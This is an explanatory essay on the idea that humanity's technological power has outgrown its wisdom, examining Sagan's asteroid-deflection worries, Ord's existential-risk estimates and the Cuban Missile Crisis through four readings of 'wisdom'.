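# Power Outpacing Wisdom as an Explanation of Human-Made Existential Risk

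## The claim and the four things "wisdom" can mean

Humanity may now have several ways to destroy itself. It built nuclear weapons in 1945, it is warming the climate, and biotechnology and artificial intelligence may bring further dangers. One common explanation is that human power has grown faster than human wisdom. Power here means the ability to change the world through technology, including the ability to do global damage. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the explanation its best-known form in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He wrote that many of the dangers do arise from science and technology, but more fundamentally they arise because "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quotes the passage with approval in *The Precipice* (2020) and builds the book's account of humanity's situation around it.

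An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become. The second part covers a worldwide collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a tyranny that never ends. A dark age that ends after some centuries does not count, however terrible. Some existential risks are natural, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Others are anthropogenic, meaning that human action causes them, and Sagan's claim concerns only these. One reason to think they are the larger share is that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, as Ord points out in a talk, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom* (2020). If natural hazards had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion. This long survival suggests that natural risk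 is low, but humanity has no comparable record of surviving nuclear weapons.

Sagan added wisdom to the familiar idea that technology is dangerous. On his account, the danger depends on the gap between power and wisdom, so the same invention should be less dangerous in a wiser society, and a society could become safer without giving up any of its technology. If power alone were the problem, a society could become safer only by having less of it. Ord thinks the problem is less an excess of technology than a lack of wisdom, and he notes that giving technology up would leave humanity exposed to asteroids. Because Sagan wrote "commensurately", he had to show only that people need more wisdom than before, not that they have become more foolish.

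The claim is only as clear as the word "wisdom", and people who made it before Sagan understood wisdom in quite different ways.

### The claim before Sagan

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) in reply to a hopeful book by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. He argued that science lets the holders of power achieve their purposes more fully, whatever those purposes are, and he judged the purposes of the rulers of his day to be mainly evil. Thirty years later, in *Knowledge and Wisdom* (1954), he wrote that his age far surpassed all earlier ones in knowledge but had seen no matching increase in wisdom, which is nearly the same claim as Sagan's.

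Albert Einstein made his version of the claim in a telegram asking several hundred prominent Americans for $200,000 for a public campaign. *Atomic Education Urged by Einstein* (New York Times, 1946) reports that he told them the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". In an interview, *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, he said the new thinking meant that nations must give up competing in arms and accept a world authority.

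The philosopher Hans Jonas made the gap between power and wisdom the starting point of an ethical theory in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He had sketched the argument in a 1972 lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*, where he described "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee" and over our power to evaluate and judge.

President Barack Obama expressed the idea in his *Remarks With Prime Minister Shinzo Abe of Japan at Hiroshima Peace Memorial* (2016): "Technological progress without an equivalent progress in human institutions can doom us." He added that the splitting of the atom requires a moral revolution as well.

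These thinkers agree that something has lagged behind but disagree about what, so accepting all their statements would not settle whether to fund a laboratory or negotiate a treaty. In 1924 Russell thought it was kindliness and organisation on a scale larger than the nation. Einstein wanted cooperation between states. Jonas thought people lacked the ability to predict and to judge, and Obama called for both better institutions and better morals. Ord lists maturity, coordination and foresight. Sagan spoke of consideration and foresight, but elsewhere in *Pale Blue Dot* he warned that a humanity slightly more "violent, shortsighted, ignorant, and selfish" would almost certainly have no future, and that list contains at least three different failings.

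### Four readings and four remedies

"Wisdom" can usefully be split into four things, and someone could have any one of them without the others. The examples below are far smaller in scale than an existential risk, but each shows one failing mostly on its own.

| Reading | What it is | Example of its absence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing what a technology will do once people use it | Doctors in the late 1950s prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women before anyone had found that it deforms the fetus | Research and testing |
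| Foresight | Looking ahead to a danger and acting on it before it arrives | Officials rehearsed a hurricane flood of New Orleans in 2004, and the city was still unprepared when Katrina came in 2005 | Early warning and precaution |
| Coordination | The ability of several parties to act together when each would gain by acting alone | Fishing fleets empty a sea that all of them want full, because another crew will catch whatever one crew spares | Treaties and enforcement |
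| Good motives | Caring enough about other people, including distant and future ones, not to harm them or risk harming them | Members of the sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, meaning to kill | Moral improvement, or restricted access to dangerous technology |

Knowledge needs the most careful handling, because the word also covers knowing how to build things, which is a form of power. Russell imagined a physicist who studies the atom out of disinterested curiosity and unintentionally gives "powerful lunatics" the means of destroying the human race. The physicist has gained knowledge but no wisdom. If know-how counted as wisdom, every scientific advance would raise both sides of Sagan's comparison at once. Jonas made the same distinction when he wrote that predictive knowledge "falls behind the technical knowledge which nourishes our power to act". He also explained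 why this gap had not troubled earlier moralists. Kant could hold that an ordinary person needs no science to know how to act well, because the effects of most actions stayed close to the person acting. Once effects spread over the globe and accumulate for generations, ignorance of them is no longer an excuse. In practice a single experiment can yield both kinds of knowledge. A laboratory that measures how a new compound kills learns what to guard against, but a poisoner could use the same results.

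Foresight, unlike knowledge, includes acting. The planners in New Orleans knew roughly what a flood would do. People can usually do without much foresight because they learn from accidents, as when the thalidomide disaster led governments to demand stricter testing of drugs. Ord stresses that this cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the first failure. Jonas went further and argued that when people cannot know a technology's ultimate effects, their ignorance is itself a reason for restraint, which he called "second best to the possession of wisdom itself". The usual objection is that such precaution is vague and would hold up useful inventions as readily as ruinous ones.

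A coordination failure is harder to see, since it can happen among people who are well informed and far-sighted. For example, two countries, A and B, might each be deciding whether to limit its arsenal or build more weapons. Each outcome has a score for each country, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A builds** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

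If B limits, A gets 4 by building and 3 by limiting. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by limiting. So A does better by building, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both countries build and each gets 2, although each would have preferred the 3 that came with mutual limits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More research or an earlier warning would not change these governments' choices, because they already know the payoffs in the table. An enforceable treaty would change those payoffs. Suppose any country that builds loses *p* points through sanctions. Building then brings 4 − *p* against a rival that limits and 2 − *p* against a rival that builds, so limiting is the better choice in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch a violation only with probability *q*, the expected penalty is *q* times *p*, and limiting is the better choice only if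 that exceeds 1. A treaty that nobody can verify therefore has no effect, however severe its sanctions.

Better motives would also get the two countries out of the trap. Suppose each government values the other country's points at some fraction *w* of its own. If B limits, A now values limiting at 3 + 3*w* and building at 4 + *w*, so it prefers to limit when *w* is more than one half. If B builds, A values limiting at 1 + 4*w* and building at 2 + 2*w*, so the threshold is again one half.

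Coordination and good motives are not interchangeable. In *Icarus*, Russell compared big businesses, and the nations that stand behind them, with football teams. Two teams could score far more by agreeing to take turns kicking the ball over both goals, but nobody proposes this because the object of a team is to win. If countries A and B care only about their lead over each other, mutual limits and mutual building both leave that lead at zero, so neither country gains by signing an agreement. Only a change of motives helps here. Coordination also falls short for people not yet born. Ord writes that existential risks call for coordination between generations as well as between countries, but a treaty requires parties who can bargain, and, as Jonas observed, "the non-existent has no lobby". The protection of future people depends mostly on whether living people care about them.

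The two remedies for bad motives are restricted access and moral improvement. Restricting access leaves the motives unchanged and narrows Sagan's gap between power and wisdom by reducing power. Moral improvement supplies the missing wisdom, but Russell saw a difficulty with it in 1924. He imagined physiologists who could inject the world's rulers with benevolence, and remarked that they would first have to take the drug themselves. Otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits.

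### Wisdom as judgement about ends

Russell's definition of wisdom does not exactly match any of the four. In *Knowledge and Wisdom* he put first a sense of proportion, the capacity to consider every important factor in a problem and give each its due weight. He added an awareness of the ends of human life, and he said the essence of wisdom was emancipation from "the tyranny of the here and now", by which he meant a gradual approach to impartiality.

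Much of this fits within the four meanings. A person who weighs all the factors must know the consequences and look ahead to them, and impartiality towards people remote in space or time is close to what good motives means here. The part left over, good judgement about which ends are worth pursuing and how much risk they justify, is a fifth candidate. It often adds little when the danger is extinction, because nearly any set of ends, good or bad, is worse served if everybody dies. It matters more for the other half of the definition of existential risk, because a kind, careful, well-informed and cooperative humanity could still settle permanently on a poor idea of the good life and so lose most of what it could have become.

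The remedy for bad judgement about ends is also less obvious than the others. Russell thought schools could teach good judgement to some degree, by setting specialised knowledge within a wider view of human affairs. Jonas was gloomier. He thought modern science had undermined the idea of an objective norm, leaving people with the "greatest capacity" while "knowing least what for", and at that point in his lecture he admitted that he was stuck.

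### Circularity and the one-at-a-time test

Russell remarked that most people would agree wisdom has lagged behind knowledge, but that "agreement ceases as soon as we attempt to define" it. That should worry anyone who finds Sagan's claim obviously true. After any disaster, it is easy to find something that somebody could have known, foreseen or agreed to, and to call people unwise. If "unwise" just means "did what led to the disaster", the claim that disasters come from a lack of wisdom is true by definition and explains nothing.

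Judging wisdom by outcomes can also mislead when a disaster is averted. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships were dropping depth charges around a Soviet submarine, and its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On the flotilla's three other submarines, their agreement would have been enough to fire, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Judged by its outcome, the episode counts as a success for human wisdom, yet Ord attributes Arkhipov's presence on board to "the purest luck". Sagan also allowed for luck when he wrote of civilisations that perish because they were "not so lucky or so prudent" as others.

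A better procedure is to test the four one at a time, asking whether supplying one would have lowered a particular danger if the other three and the technology had stayed the same. To avoid hindsight, one has to specify what supplying it would have involved at the time, such as which experiment someone could have run or which agreement which governments would have signed. If none of the four would have lowered the danger, Sagan's diagnosis fails in that case and power alone is to blame. Because this result is possible, the claim is not circular.

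Thalidomide was clearly a failure of knowledge. The doctors already wished their patients well, so better motives would have changed little, while a proper test of the drug in pregnancy would have stopped the prescriptions. In the Tokyo attack, more knowledge would have made matters worse, since a sect that understood nerve gas better could have killed more people. Russell wrote that, without kindly impulses, science makes people "more cleverly diabolic". Coordination can also make matters worse. Russell blamed most of the harm done by science and industry on their having organised each nation internally without organising the nations together, so anyone who supplies coordination in the test has to say who is coordinating with whom.

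In the arms race, either an enforceable treaty or moderate concern for the other side would have been enough, so both pass the test. The test can identify remedies that would have worked, but not how much to blame the lack of each one. Its answers are also judgements about a history that did not happen, so nobody can check them by experiment.

A more serious limit of testing each kind of wisdom alone is that some dangers take two kinds to prevent. Suppose that a solvent is slowly poisoning the oceans, that nobody has discovered this, and that every country profits from making it whatever the others do. If governments learned of the poison, each would keep producing the solvent, because its own restraint would hardly help the sea. If they had a working treaty organisation but didn't know about the poison, they would have no reason to put the solvent on its agenda. Knowledge and coordination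 would remove the danger only together. So if each of the four kinds fails alone, one still has to test the six pairs, and in principle the larger combinations, before concluding that no amount of wisdom would have helped.

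## Carl Sagan and the danger of deflecting asteroids

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Carl Sagan imagined the gap between power and wisdom arising on other planets too, in "a familiar progression, transpiring on many worlds". A planet forms, life appears on it, and intelligence evolves. The inhabitants discover laws of nature and learn that this knowledge lets them save lives and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Soon afterwards they build devices that can alter their whole world. Some civilisations then "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come safely through what Sagan called the time of perils, while the others perish.

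The time of perils is a temporary period of high self-inflicted risk. Sagan thought humanity had only just entered it, since no earlier species on Earth had been able to wipe itself out. He estimated that someone who landed on Earth at a random moment in its history would have less than one chance in 10 million of arriving during these few centuries. Nobody has observed another civilisation, so the progression he described is not evidence of how many survive. It does show that Sagan saw the danger as part of a stage of development, whichever nation or weapon brought it about.

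Sagan wanted selective limits on technology and rejected a general retreat from it. He argued that a simple farming society would need strict controls on new knowledge, and that giving an elite the power to enforce them would invite abuse and eventually rebellion. Hunting and gathering could feed at most a few tens of millions of people. Either way, people would be helpless when a large asteroid arrived, as one eventually will. Sagan concluded that every civilisation that lasts must learn to travel in space and move asteroids, so he could not consistently support a permanent ban on that power.

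Sagan wrote that the new powers call for "consideration and foresight". Foresight is one of the four readings of wisdom. "Consideration" can mean careful thought, or it can mean thought for other people, which is close to good motives. Other passages in the book bring in the remaining two readings, knowledge and coordination. His list of self-made dangers gives the date of each invention and the date when people understood what it could do. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, for example, and he dated an understanding of the global effects of thermonuclear war to 1983, which is a 38-year gap in knowledge. He also feared that quarrelling nations would block the changes needed, which is a failure of coordination. Sagan therefore had all four readings in mind at some point. His general statements do not show which mattered most, but his argument about asteroids is more specific.

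### How a defence could become a weapon

A small change in an asteroid's speed, made early, greatly changes its later position. If the asteroid simply drifted off its old path, a push of about 2 centimetres per second would move it sideways by the Earth's radius, some 6,400 kilometres, in ten years. The most discussed method in the 1990s was to set off nuclear explosions just above the asteroid's surface. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), Sagan and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised against a single large blast, because a sudden change in speed of more than about 1 metre per second would break the asteroid apart. They thought it prudent to "herd" the asteroid with several explosions of up to 20 megatons each and measure its orbit after every one.

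Anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer a harmless one into it. Sagan and Ostro's example was 1991 OA, an object about a kilometre across that will pass within 4.5 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit in 2070. They calculated that about 60 megatons of explosions, used in the right way, would put it on a collision course with the Earth. Astronomers then knew of about 100 objects of that size near the Earth, and only about one of these a century would come close enough to be diverted. Sagan and Ostro estimated that there were about 2,000 in total. If all of them were catalogued, an attacker could expect a suitable one roughly every five years.

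The idea was older than their article. In the early 1980s, some American weapons officials had suspected the Soviet Union of planning to use asteroids in a first strike, under the name "Ivan's Hammer". Sagan was more worried about a ruler who wanted destruction for its own sake. He recalled that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945. Hitler's subordinates did not carry out the order, but Sagan argued that the crew of an asteroid mission might not refuse, because a secretive dictatorship could tell them that the asteroid was already heading for the Earth and that pushing it would save everyone. He also warned that religious fanatics or careless technicians might cause an impact.

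Sagan compared the problem to the fate of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily. Its people drained a marsh to stop a pestilence, and an enemy army then crossed the dry ground and killed them.

### Comparing the two chances

Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, ruin agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. They estimated that such impacts happen about once every 500,000 years on average, which makes the chance of one about 1 in 500,000 in any year and 1 in 5,000 in any century.

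Suppose that deflection technology would stop every natural impact and that a deliberate impact would be just as deadly as a natural one. The technology would then replace the natural risk of 1 in 500,000 per year with the risk that somebody uses it to cause an impact. If the yearly chance of such misuse is higher than 1 in 500,000, the technology would kill more people than it saves on average.

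Sagan and Ostro gave no figure for *m*, saying only that it was unknown but probably much higher than *n*. If the chance of misuse were 1% per century, *m* would be 50 times *n*.

The threshold is even lower if engineers can wait to build deflection technology until it is needed. Astronomers can predict a collision with a tracked asteroid decades ahead, which leaves time to build the means to deflect it. Having the technology early helps only against untracked objects. A proposed survey called Spaceguard was expected to find more than 95% of kilometre-sized objects within 30 years for $300 million, which would leave 5% of the natural risk.

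| Share of large asteroids tracked | Yearly natural risk that early technology could remove | Chance of misuse per century that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Toby Ord reasons the same way in *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across at 1 in 6,000 for an average century, but at only 1 in 120,000 for the next century, because astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and none of those found is on course to hit Earth.

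These numbers are rough. In *Pale Blue Dot* Sagan used an interval of 200,000 years for impacts that threaten civilisation, which multiplies every threshold by 2.5. Comets are a bigger complication. Sagan and Ostro thought they might make up a quarter of the hazard, and those on very long orbits arrive with only a few months' warning, so a survey of asteroids doesn't reduce the risk from them. A quarter of the natural risk is 1 in 2 million a year, five times the risk left by untracked asteroids. A ready defence that could stop comets would therefore be worth more than the table shows, but Sagan and Ostro thought civilisation probably couldn't afford one.

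### Surveying first and building later

They therefore advised governments to pay for the survey, which was cheap and good science, but to put off developing the means of deflection until astronomers found an object on a collision course. Sagan expected the wait to last at least decades and probably centuries, during which people could "rebuild political institutions". They could then slowly learn to move asteroids, starting with those less than 100 metres across.

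Sagan's concern about deflection led to a disagreement with Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb. In *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth*, David Morrison, a NASA scientist who knew both men, recalls that they agreed the hazard was real and that a survey should come first. Teller also wanted to develop and test nuclear defences straight away, so they disagreed about timing and about how far to trust the people who would hold the technology.

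Sagan's remedy changes the order in which humanity gains new powers. A society that adopts it is safer because the dangerous tool does not exist yet and telescopes have made that tool less urgent, although the policy does not by itself make the society kinder, better informed about the effects of deflection or better organised. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general policy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Sagan hoped that wisdom would grow in the meantime, and he wanted people to pace their work in space by their political progress on Earth, but the delay only leaves time for this to happen. If institutions did not improve for two centuries, humanity would face the same choice at the end, though it would have avoided two centuries of exposure to misuse.

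Adopting the policy does take some wisdom, because somebody has to see the danger before the technology exists, and every country able to build it has to choose not to.

Sagan's own description shows a weakness in the policy. He wrote that large telescopes, precise rockets and thermonuclear weapons "all exist today", and he expected all but perhaps the last to improve. Governments will go on developing these technologies for other reasons, whatever they decide about asteroids. Postponing deflection only prevents them from practising how to combine the technologies, which may be a small part of what an attacker needs. The survey could also help an attacker, because a complete list of orbits shows which asteroids are easiest to divert as well as where the danger is. Sagan called the survey "a kind of booby trap" for another reason, because maps crowded with thousands of orbits might frighten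 the public into demanding defences against asteroids that posed no threat.

### Whether anyone would choose an asteroid

Even a low threshold matters only if someone might want to use an asteroid as a weapon. *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* (2002), a study by RAND, an American research institute that advises the military, concluded that cheaper weapons would be more attractive than asteroids.

Finding a suitable asteroid would be the easy part of an attack. Asteroids between 100 and a few hundred metres across hit the Earth only once in a few thousand years. Iron ones about 10 metres across, which can explode with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb, strike land about once a century. But many more of both kinds pass by. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, and a circle with that radius has 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. An attacker who could divert any asteroid passing through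 it might find a candidate every few weeks or months.

Moving the asteroid is much harder. RAND estimated that an asteroid due to pass midway between the Earth and the Moon would need a push of at least several tens of metres per second. That is over a thousand times the 2 centimetres per second in the earlier example, partly because the asteroid has much further to move and partly because an attacker cannot wait ten years. RAND imagined a solar-powered machine on the asteroid that would fling pieces of it into space at a kilometre per second, tens of thousands of times.

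The attacker would also have to aim the asteroid precisely. An error of 1% in the push could shift the point of impact by about 1,000 kilometres, and hitting a particular large target would require control to 1 part in 10,000. Months would pass between the decision and the impact, and the victim could use them to force the attacker to call it off. The project would cost at least ten times as much as developing nuclear weapons, and anyone who could afford it could get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons sooner.

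Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors to charity, argues in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that better deflection technology helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to hit the Earth, a small target in a very large space, while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss. Because the asteroid is slow and easy to see, a defender with the same technology could push it off course again.

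Much of this applies less to the person Sagan feared than to a government that wants a usable threat. Someone who wants to kill everybody does not mind that the weapon is indiscriminate and need not aim at a city. By RAND's rule of thumb, an attacker who only needs to hit the Earth could be off by about 6%, because the planet's radius is 6,400 kilometres. That is some 600 times the error allowed when aiming at a particular target. The objection about cost still holds, because a contagious biological weapon would be simpler and much cheaper, as Founders Pledge points out.

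The two sides also disagree about the effect of many countries having the technology. Sagan considered it as a deterrent and dismissed it, because a rival's power to move asteroids would not restrain a madman who wanted a global catastrophe. Founders Pledge considers interception, which does not depend on the attacker's motives. But the defender must notice the diversion in time and have a rocket ready, so interception requires the technology that Sagan wanted to postpone.

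Ord thinks humanity handles asteroids better than any other existential risk. He considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but adds that it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. Both can be true because the survey has put the natural risk so low. The critics give good reasons to think misuse is improbable, but arguments about cost and convenience can hardly show that its chance is below 1 in 120,000 per century.

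Sagan and Ostro's estimate of 1.5 billion deaths would have left most of the world's population alive, so an impact on that scale might not be an existential catastrophe. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was at least 10 kilometres across. A rock that size has about a thousand times the mass of a one-kilometre rock and takes about a thousand times the push to divert, so the misuse most likely to end humanity is also by far the hardest to carry out.

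Founders Pledge acknowledges that the danger could grow if people settle other planets. A colony on Mars could bombard Earth with asteroids without suffering the resulting change in climate, and it would probably have to move asteroids for mining anyway.

### DART, Hera and the state of planetary defence

On 26 September 2022 NASA deflected an asteroid, which Sagan had wanted to postpone, although it used a far weaker tool than a nuclear explosion. Its DART spacecraft, about two metres across without its solar panels, hit Dimorphos at 22,000 kilometres per hour. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide and circles a larger asteroid, Didymos. Stevenson, in *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, reports that scientists had expected the collision alone to change the time of each orbit by seven minutes. The change was about 33 minutes, because debris flying off the surface gave the asteroid an extra push.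 Sagan and Ostro had set such collisions aside in 1994, thinking them either too weak or unlikely to be available soon.

DART supports the critics' point about aiming. It pushed its target asteroid nearly five times as hard as expected, which would help a defender, but an attacker who could tolerate an error of at most 6% would have missed the Earth.

This uncertainty may shrink. The European spacecraft Hera reached the pair in November 2026 to examine the damage, according to ABC News' *Europe's Hera spacecraft begins close inspections of asteroid rammed by NASA* (2026). *Hera spacecraft gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid* (Lea, 2026) reports that the first close images show DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater the size of a sports stadium, spanning the asteroid's entire width. Such measurements should help engineers predict the effect of the next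 push, but they would also help an attacker aim an asteroid.

Sagan's fear of public alarm was tested on a small scale in February 2025, when NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%. The estimate fell almost to zero within days as astronomers refined the orbit. Sagan had proposed countering such alarm with accurate orbits, realistic assessments of danger, and public education.

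Governments have not agreed on who should control asteroid deflection. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), an American research organisation, describes a split between experts who would have the United States act alone and experts who prefer an international agency, and a worry that countries given the technology might misuse it. Treaties of 1963 and 1967 prohibit nuclear explosions in space and the stationing of nuclear weapons there, but *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020) notes that some of the most promising ways to stop an asteroid need nuclear devices. Sagan assumed that nobody would let a treaty prevent deflection if a large asteroid were coming, but he warned that loosening the rules in advance might make countries less watchful about warheads in space.

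### Applying the one-at-a-time test

The test concerns the danger that someone uses deflection technology to cause an impact. Because the test holds the technology fixed, delaying the technology, as Sagan proposed, cannot count as a gain in wisdom. The question is what effect each kind of wisdom would have once the technology exists.

More knowledge would not remove the danger, since people have understood for decades that a method for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. A fuller catalogue of asteroids and better models of how they respond to a push would make an attack easier, though they would also prevent some accidents. Sagan described a proposal to bring asteroids into orbit for mining by slowing them in the Earth's atmosphere. He thought it foolhardy because a small navigation error could cause an impact.

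Foresight would do more to reduce the risk. A government that took the warning seriously could track the asteroids that are easiest to divert and keep a second rocket ready to undo a hostile push. Both measures would help even if the attacker's motives stayed the same, and one rich country could pay for them alone.

Coordination would help if several countries ran every mission together, because a plotter would then have to deceive foreign partners as well as the crew. The sanctions that would end an ordinary arms race would not deter a ruler who wants everyone dead, because they rely on the violator's wish to avoid a loss. But if RAND is right that asteroids make poor weapons, most governments would gain little by breaking a treaty on asteroid deflection, so it should be easier to keep than one on nuclear arms.

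Good motives would end deliberate misuse only if everyone able to order an asteroid's diversion had them. If most people's motives improved but one dictator's did not, most of the danger would remain. Better motives would also do little to prevent mistakes by well-meaning technicians.

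## Toby Ord's picture of humanity as an imprudent adolescent

Sagan discussed power and wisdom in a few passages of a book about space. In *The Precipice*, Ord developed the same idea into a full argument, with a history of how humanity gained its power and an estimate of how dangerous that power has become.

Ord traces humanity's power to cooperation. A lone early human was not exceptional, but bands of a few dozen could work together, and each generation could pass its small improvements on to the next. Three later changes sped this up. The Agricultural Revolution began about 10,000 years ago and cut the land needed to support one person by a factor of a hundred, which allowed cities and then states to form. By 2,000 years ago, Han China had united sixty million people. The Scientific Revolution, some 400 years ago, gave people a systematic way to test explanations and discard bad ones.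 The Industrial Revolution gave them access to the energy in coal and other fossil fuels, and machines to turn it into work.

Ord thinks that since the first atomic explosion, in 1945, humanity's growing power has made it a greater danger to itself than nature is. Its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". If power keeps growing faster than wisdom, people will gain new ways to cause a catastrophe without a matching ability to avoid one, and the risk will rise each century. Humanity cannot survive many centuries of rising risk, so Ord concludes that this period, which he calls the Precipice, will last a few centuries at most. It will end when people either bring the risk down and keep it down or destroy themselves.

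The book's opening chapter documents the growth of humanity's power in detail but offers much less evidence that wisdom has failed to keep up. Most of the difficulties with the argument stem from this shortage of evidence.

### How large Ord thinks the risk is

Ord's best guess is that humanity faced about a 1 in 100 risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century. He puts the existential risk in this century at about 1 in 6. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 48% chance of lasting four more centuries and a 16% chance of lasting ten.

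These figures are personal judgements. Nobody can observe how often civilisations like this one destroy themselves, so Ord weighed the evidence about each danger and chose a number. He gives numbers because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the purpose of the figures is "to show the right order of magnitude". Another writer with much the same view of the danger could reach a very different number. Sagan, for example, estimated in 1980 that humanity had a 60% chance of dying out within a hundred years, according to The New York Review of Books.

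In his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, given in February 2024, four years after the book appeared, Ord reassessed four of the largest risks. He gave no new numbers and said none of the old ones had "moved that far", but he did say which way he thought the risks had moved.

| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years (2020) | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with people's | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
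| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

Artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics make up about four-fifths of the 1 in 6 risk. Neither was a serious threat for most of the twentieth century, so the jump from 1 in 100 to 1 in 6 comes mainly from new technology. This growth in power would have raised the risk even if people had stayed exactly as wise as before. Ord's book called the case for risk from artificial intelligence speculative, but in the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) he said it was "certainly less speculative now".

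Ord's two reasons for lowering his estimate of climate risk help separate the readings of wisdom. Countries have cut emissions below the worst path that scientists had considered, and climate scientists have narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from between 1.5 and 4.5°C to between 2.5 and 4°C. Cutting emissions made the world safer, while the better estimate only showed that the world had been somewhat safer than people feared, although it also helps governments decide what to do next. Better knowledge can therefore lower an estimate of risk even when nobody has reduced the risk itself.

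### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Ord uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 to show that a few people's mistakes can endanger everyone. He describes several narrow escapes, including Vasili Arkhipov's refusal to fire a nuclear torpedo.

President Kennedy had agreed that if anyone shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack the island at once, without another meeting of his advisers. On 27 October a Soviet general shot one down, against explicit orders from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy changed his mind and sent a secret ultimatum, which threatened an attack if the Soviets did not agree within 24 hours to remove their missiles, or if another plane was lost. Khrushchev knew he could not stop Cuban gunners from firing at the next plane, so he hurried to announce the withdrawal before the morning flights.

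The Americans expected that if they attacked Cuba with conventional weapons, the Soviets would respond with conventional weapons too. They did not know that the Soviets had 158 nuclear warheads on the island, more than 90 of them meant for use against an invasion. Khrushchev had at first left the decision to fire those weapons to the local commander, and Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons if the Americans landed.

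Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. Ord, taking the hidden warheads into account, puts it between 10% and 50%. He does not think such a war would necessarily have ended humanity. If, as he estimates, the whole twentieth century carried a 1% existential risk, and the crisis alone carried at least a 10% chance of nuclear war, then the chance that such a war would have been an existential catastrophe was at most one in ten. If the chance of war was 50%, it was at most one in fifty.

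Foresight would have removed much of the danger. The Soviet navy could have required a third officer's consent on all four submarines, and Khrushchev could have kept control of the battlefield weapons from the start. Both measures were easy to take, and neither needed American cooperation.

Coordination would have helped too, though the two leaders were not in the prisoner's dilemma shown in the arms race table. Neither would have gained by starting a nuclear war, and both resisted more aggressive advisers. They needed a quick and trustworthy way to talk, and their governments set up a direct line in 1963. The prisoner's dilemma better fits the years before the crisis, when each side added to its arsenal because the other might do the same.

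Ignorance of what the technology would do was a smaller problem. Nobody had yet worked out that smoke from burning cities might chill the whole planet, but both leaders knew what nuclear weapons do to a city. The Americans lacked information about their opponent. Kennedy would probably have been much warier of invading if he had known about the 158 warheads, but only the Soviets could have told him, and they kept the warheads secret because of the rivalry.

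The Cuban Missile Crisis is only weak evidence that leaders lacked good motives. Castro is the clearest exception, since he knew that the response he was asking for would destroy Cuba. The crisis therefore supports Ord's complaint about foresight and coordination better than a general complaint about human selfishness.

### What Ord means by wisdom

In the book, Ord lists maturity, coordination and foresight together. In an April 2020 podcast interview, he defined wisdom as "our ability to make wise decisions for human future". This definition is circular, so his examples show his meaning more clearly.

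Ord's main example compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years, and humanity is about 200,000 years old. If a million years were an 80-year human life, humanity would be 16, strong enough to get into serious trouble but not yet careful enough to avoid it. In his 2020 talk *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord compares a four-year election cycle to the next four hours of this person's life. Politicians whom people call visionary look about three elections ahead, or half a day on this scale. On this picture, humanity is risking its long-term future for the sake of the very near term.

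The exact figure is a little under three hours, but a larger problem is that the comparison depends on how long one assumes humanity will last. If humanity survived for the roughly one billion years that the Earth may stay habitable, a four-year term would correspond to about ten seconds, and a thousand-year plan would cover less than an hour. Almost any planning looks reckless against a long enough future, so the ratio cannot show how far ahead a wise government should look. Governments should be judged by whether they look far enough ahead to deal with the dangers they are creating, and that may take decades rather than millennia.

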